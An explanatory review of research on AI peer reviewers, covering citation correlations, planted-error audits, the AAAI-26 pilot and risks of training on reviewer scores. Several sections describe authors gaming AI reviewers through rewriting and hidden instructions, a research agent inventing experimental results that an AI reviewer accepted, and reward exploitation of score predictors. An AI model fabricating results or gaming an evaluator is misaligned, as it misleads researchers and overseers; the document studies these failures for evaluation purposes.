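A program that is wrong about many papers can still be useful for a first pass, because its predictions are most reliable for the weakest ones. It is also cheap. The AAAI-26 conference generated reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

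### Do decisions track quality?

Nobody has a direct measure of a paper's quality, so researchers compare reviewers' scores with a later outcome, usually citations. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* did this for 126 ICLR 2025 papers. An earlier version of the analysis found weak correlations with citations, 0.19 for human review and 0.20 for a language model's Elo ranking, and its researchers concluded that the two were equally good.

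Those correlations came from bad data. The first source listed 57% of the papers as uncited after 12 months, while a better source listed 8%. The researchers describe the earlier correlations as much weaker than the new ones. With the new counts, the ten papers that human reviewers had scored highest included 5 of the 13 most cited. Ten random papers would include one on average, and five or more only about once in a thousand times. The top ten in the model's Elo ranking included two, and two or more would occur by chance over a quarter of the time. The top ten in the model's Swiss-style tournament ranking included four, so the sample is too small to show that people are better than models at identifying papers that will be highly cited.

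Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores predict citations poorly. Rasool and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18, and Cortes and Lawrence found none among the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. But the decisions weren't necessarily arbitrary. Committees had already removed most of the weak papers, and a correlation shrinks when the remaining papers are more alike.

Citations are also a flawed measure of quality. Papers on popular topics collect more of them, and acceptance itself brings a paper attention. Citations can therefore make a committee look better at judging quality than it was.

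ICLR's ratings may also contain less information than they used to. Arbuzov and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025, the spread of ratings between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, while the spread among reviews of the same paper fell by only a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05. If reviewers see less difference between papers and disagree almost as much as before, decisions depend more on who reviews a paper, and matching those decisions is weaker evidence of good judgment.

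### Predicting citations instead

Rasool and colleagues designed their citation predictor, ReviewGuard, to avoid relying on the committee's judgment. They first trained a small Qwen model to imitate human reviews of 16,861 papers. They then used reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers whose citations they knew. For each paper, the model gave a rating from 1 to 10 and earned

reward = 10 − 1.8 × |rating − target| + bonus

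The target rating is the number of citations divided by 5, capped at 10, so a paper with 50 citations should get the top rating. The bonus is 4 points for giving at least a 7 to a paper with more than 150 citations.

Across the 2,365 rejected papers that other venues later published, ReviewGuard's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with citations. The main reported result covers only the 1,000 most cited of these papers, where the correlation was 0.78 for ReviewGuard's ratings and 0.49 for the original reviewers' ratings. An editor couldn't select papers this way, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be most cited.

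The human figure of 0.49 is hard to reconcile with the average ratings that Rasool and colleagues list. The 100 most-cited papers had an average human rating of 5.32 and the 100 least-cited had 5.06, with no steady decline in between. If papers' ratings typically differ by about a point, averages this close imply a correlation of around 0.05. A correlation that low would widen ReviewGuard's lead, but the mismatch also casts doubt on the calculation.

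ReviewGuard may be predicting popularity more than judging research. When Rasool and colleagues removed everything but the title and abstract from each paper, the correlation changed by less than 0.04. Simple statistical models using features such as topic, year, venue and authors reached a correlation of 0.53. ReviewGuard also gave a score of 7 or higher to only 9.5% of the 211 papers with at least 29 citations, though human reviewers gave one to just 1.4%.

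Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing on citations is circular. They did not test whether authors could manipulate the score, and they advise against using it to accept, reject or deprioritize papers.

### Does the system use the right reasons?

Simple counts, such as a paper's length, already predict 61% of ICLR decisions. A system that favors long papers may be rewarding the extra evidence or the length itself. To tell which, researchers need papers whose appearance and substance are not linked in the usual way.

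Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) created such papers in *LLM-REVal*. Their AI reviewer, based on DeepSeek-R1, simulates three reviewers, a rebuttal and an area chair. In a first check against 100 ICLR 2025 decisions, it matched 73.7%. The test was easy because the rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9, which left out many borderline cases. Many developers would still take this result as proof that the reviewer works.

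Li and colleagues then took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had a research agent write 100 more on the same keywords. Running real experiments would have taken too long, so the agent made up plausible results. The AI reviewer still scored the machine-written paper higher in 66% of pairs and the human-written one higher in 26%. It accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones.

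Li and colleagues had human judges compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer most strongly favored the machine-written paper. The judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of their comparisons and the machine-written one in 33.3%. With so few pairs, their preference could be due to chance, but they should have clearly favored the machine-written papers if the AI reviewer had been detecting quality.

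Writing style seems to be one cause. When a language model reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Subject matter may be another. Among human-written papers, those with more words about risks, bias or limitations in their abstracts got lower scores. This is a correlation, so those papers may have differed in other ways. But 5% of the human-written papers were still below the acceptance threshold after five rounds of revision, and ICLR had accepted one of them.

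### Can authors raise the score without improving the research?

Baumann and colleagues tested how easily an author could raise an AI reviewer's score. They gave a language model the source text of a paper and an AI review of it, then asked the model to rewrite the paper. They call this paper laundering, and it costs about 25 cents per paper. They tested 60 ICLR 2026 papers with all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, without any new experiments. The gain was statistically significant in nearly every combination. It tended to be larger when the reviewer was a GPT model, like the rewriters, than when it was Claude.

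The higher scores are unlikely to reflect a real improvement, such as clearer writing. Baumann and colleagues compared the wording before and after and found mostly stylistic changes, such as more hedging words like "may" and more emphatic ones like "robust". Some edits went further, but most of these added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. A more direct test would be to have human experts score both versions without knowing which was which.

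A conference could respond by giving the AI reviewer a stricter prompt. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compares five AI reviewers with human ratings of 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five gave higher average ratings than people did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points, while with a strict prompt, three gave lower ratings than people. But a stricter prompt lowers scores in general, so it wouldn't necessarily remove an advantage that only rewritten papers have.

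Some authors have also hidden instructions for AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Rewriting is harder to ban because conferences generally allow authors to use AI to improve their prose.

If many authors rewrite their papers this way, past accuracy will become a poor guide to future accuracy, because nobody wrote the papers in an old test to score well with the program being tested. Rewriting could also make papers more alike. Baumann and colleagues found that the abstracts and introductions of their 60 papers were, on average, 6.5% more similar to one another after the rewrite.

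### When AI reviewers agree with each other

Several AI reviewers may correct one another's mistakes, as members of a committee can, but this works less well if they all make the same mistakes.

Baumann and colleagues used software to turn each review into a list of numbers representing its content and wording, then compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means two reviews are essentially the same. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 for AI models and 0.81 for people. For reviews of different papers, the averages were 0.65 for GPT-5.1, 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for people. The models reuse stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, while no phrase in the human reviews appeared in more than 1%.

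The difference was much smaller among the official reviews at ICLR 2026, with values of 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers there probably used many different models and prompts, while Baumann and colleagues used a single prompt in their own test.

Scores follow the same pattern. AI scores correlate far more closely with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15), while two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18. These figures show how much is gained by averaging more reviewers. The average of *k* AI scores should correlate with a new human reviewer's score at

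0.15 × √*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.49)

For human reviewers, 0.18 replaces both 0.15 and 0.49.

| Reviewers averaged | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.21 | 0.42 |

Adding AI reviewers soon stops helping because they mostly repeat one another. They could agree because they all detect something real that people miss, which would count as error when their scores are compared with human scores. But Li and colleagues found that several different models shared a preference for machine-written papers, which makes this explanation less likely.

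Baumann and colleagues use the same reasoning to answer the argument that human reviewers are also biased. Different people have different biases, which partly cancel out when a committee combines their opinions. If every reviewer is the same model, or a similar one, the biases add up, and an author who finds a way to get a favorable review from one can use it on all of them.

### Are the criticisms any good?

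A verdict can be right for the wrong reasons, so another approach is to grade the reviews themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI agents, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column shows how often a criticism met all three standards, averaged over papers.

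| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Its lead in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models were level with the best human.

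The comparison favors the AI agents in one respect, because the prompt limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the average human review contained almost nine and could include minor requests. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 received 259. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review, even though a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were useful. The scientists could also recognize the AI criticisms by their format. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

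About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. But pairs of criticisms from two different AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

In their comments, the scientists most often faulted the AI reviewers for lacking knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2, for example, criticized a particle-physics paper for leaving out details that teams at CERN routinely keep internal. The AI reviewers also reported information as missing when it was in the paper. The scientists praised them for checking statistics and reading code, which people rarely have time to do.

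### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26 tried AI reviews on live submissions. Its system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code and search the web, and it criticized and revised its draft before finalizing the review.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses about human and AI reviews from authors, reviewers and the people overseeing them. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages, on a scale from −2 to 2, were 0.67 for finding technical errors and 0.61 for raising new points. On the other three criteria, respondents thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues more, made more technical errors and gave slightly more bad suggestions.

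About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their opinion of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the system was poor at judging novelty and significance, which matter a great deal for acceptance. Answering was voluntary and the AI reviews were labeled, so attitudes to AI may have influenced the results. Because every paper got an AI review, the pilot can't show whether the reviews led to better decisions.

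### Finding planted errors

Opinions about reviews are subjective, but researchers can also plant errors in papers and count how many a reviewer finds. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 flaws into papers from AAAI-25. A model given a single prompt found 43% of them, and the full AAAI-26 system found 64%. The full system found 76% of the correctness flaws but only 45% of the significance flaws. It had detected 53% of the significance flaws at an earlier stage but left some of them out of the final review.

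In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and wrong signs in equations to citations that reverse what the cited paper found. The researchers ran 12 AI reviewers on the altered preprints, and on clean copies to count false alarms. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had caught the errors, and a person checked the panel's decisions on only one paper.

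Three of the reviewers were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions. Konan and colleagues had tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ICLR decisions, so we can compare these two models' results on both tasks.

| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics errors found, short prompt | 60.5% | 11.9% |
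| Astrophysics errors found, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 37.3% |
| Machine-learning errors found, short prompt | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine-learning errors found, detailed prompt | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ICLR decisions matched, best result | 64.4% | 65.1% |

The two models match decisions equally well, but with the short prompt GPT-5.5 finds more than five times as many errors. The comparison is rough because the studies used different papers and prompts, but a gap this large suggests that predicting decisions and finding errors are largely separate skills.

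Other systems show the same split. GPT-5.5, run as a coding agent, was too strict and matched only 55% of decisions. PaperScorer, the best predictor, outputs a single word, so it can't identify faults. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, found less than 2% of the planted errors, even in machine-learning papers. Training on human reviews evidently did little to help it check papers.

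An automated reviewer can have one of the two skills without the other, because a committee may accept a paper with a wrong sign in an equation, which the authors can fix, and reject an error-free paper that adds little to earlier work. Zubeldia and colleagues left novelty and significance out of their test because they are hard to score objectively.

For most systems, the judges considered less than 10% of the flags on clean papers clearly wrong. Flags about mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Neither study had people look for the planted errors, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have found more.

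### When the score becomes the target

Automated research puts much more pressure on a predictor than a conference does, because a research system can use the score to pick its best paper out of many, or train on the score as a reward.

Even simply picking the highest-scoring paper exaggerates its quality. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and keeps the one with the highest PaperScorer score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. PaperScorer's scores have a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings on ICLR papers, so the winner's expected human rating is only 0.48 × 2.5, or 1.2 standard deviations above average. More than half of the apparent gain is error that happened to favor this paper. Selection still helps as long as the correlation holds.

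The correlation may not hold if the system can change its papers to raise the predicted score, because it will tend to make whichever changes do so with the least time and money. A rewrite that adds 0.45 points costs 25 cents, while a good experiment can take weeks. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

In the simulation by Li and colleagues, the research agent revised its rejected papers using the AI reviewer's comments. After two revisions, the reviewer had accepted every machine-written paper, although all the results were still made up. The revisions did bring some improvements, which people found for 47% of the 174 criticisms they checked that rewriting could address. Human reviewers can miss invented results too, but training on this reviewer's score would reward a made-up experiment as much as a real one.

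A better predictor of human opinion would remove some of these problems. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate research hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. AI judges' ratings correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 at most. On a scale from 1 to 9, two of the judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (7.30 to 6.20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash). Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it did up to 27% better than the leading AI judges.

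But scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses they thought were probably true, and novelty mattered less than half as much. A research system trained to please them could propose mostly safe ideas.

### What evidence each use would need

Advising authors is the best-supported use of an automated reviewer. Its value depends on whether the criticisms are correct and useful, which the scientists' ratings and the planted-error tests measure directly. Authors can ignore a bad suggestion, so mistakes do little harm. But a short list of criticisms doesn't show that a paper is sound. In an automated follow-up to the study of *Nature* papers, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but they covered only 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. A trial could go further by giving AI feedback to a random half of authors and having experts compare the final papers without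 knowing who received it.

Organizers who use a program for triage need to know how many good papers it would wrongly flag in a new year, including when authors have rewritten their papers to score higher. They also need to know how a flag affects the people who see it. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of ICLR 2025 reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews changed them, so a flag could well influence human judgment. NeurIPS 2026 set up an experiment that could measure such effects. It randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with free use of a language model, or with structured AI help, and area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which group they came from.

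Letting a program decide would require evidence that its decisions are at least as good as a committee's, and agreement with the committee can't provide that. A more useful test would have new experts judge only the papers on which the program and the committee reached different decisions, without seeing either decision. If the experts agreed with the program at least half the time, that would be evidence in its favor. Baumann and colleagues would also require tests against manipulation, a low rate of false alarms, and public prompts and model versions. Even then, they argue, the research community would have to settle who is responsible when the program is wrong.

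A predictor used as a training signal needs the most demanding test, because the papers it will have to score don't exist until training is under way. Developers would have to sample papers from the research system at several points during training and have people rate them, without using those ratings as a reward. If the predictor's scores keep rising while the human ratings stay flat, the system has started to exploit the predictor. Developers should also rerun some of the experiments, since neither the predictor nor a human reader can determine from a paper alone whether its results are real.
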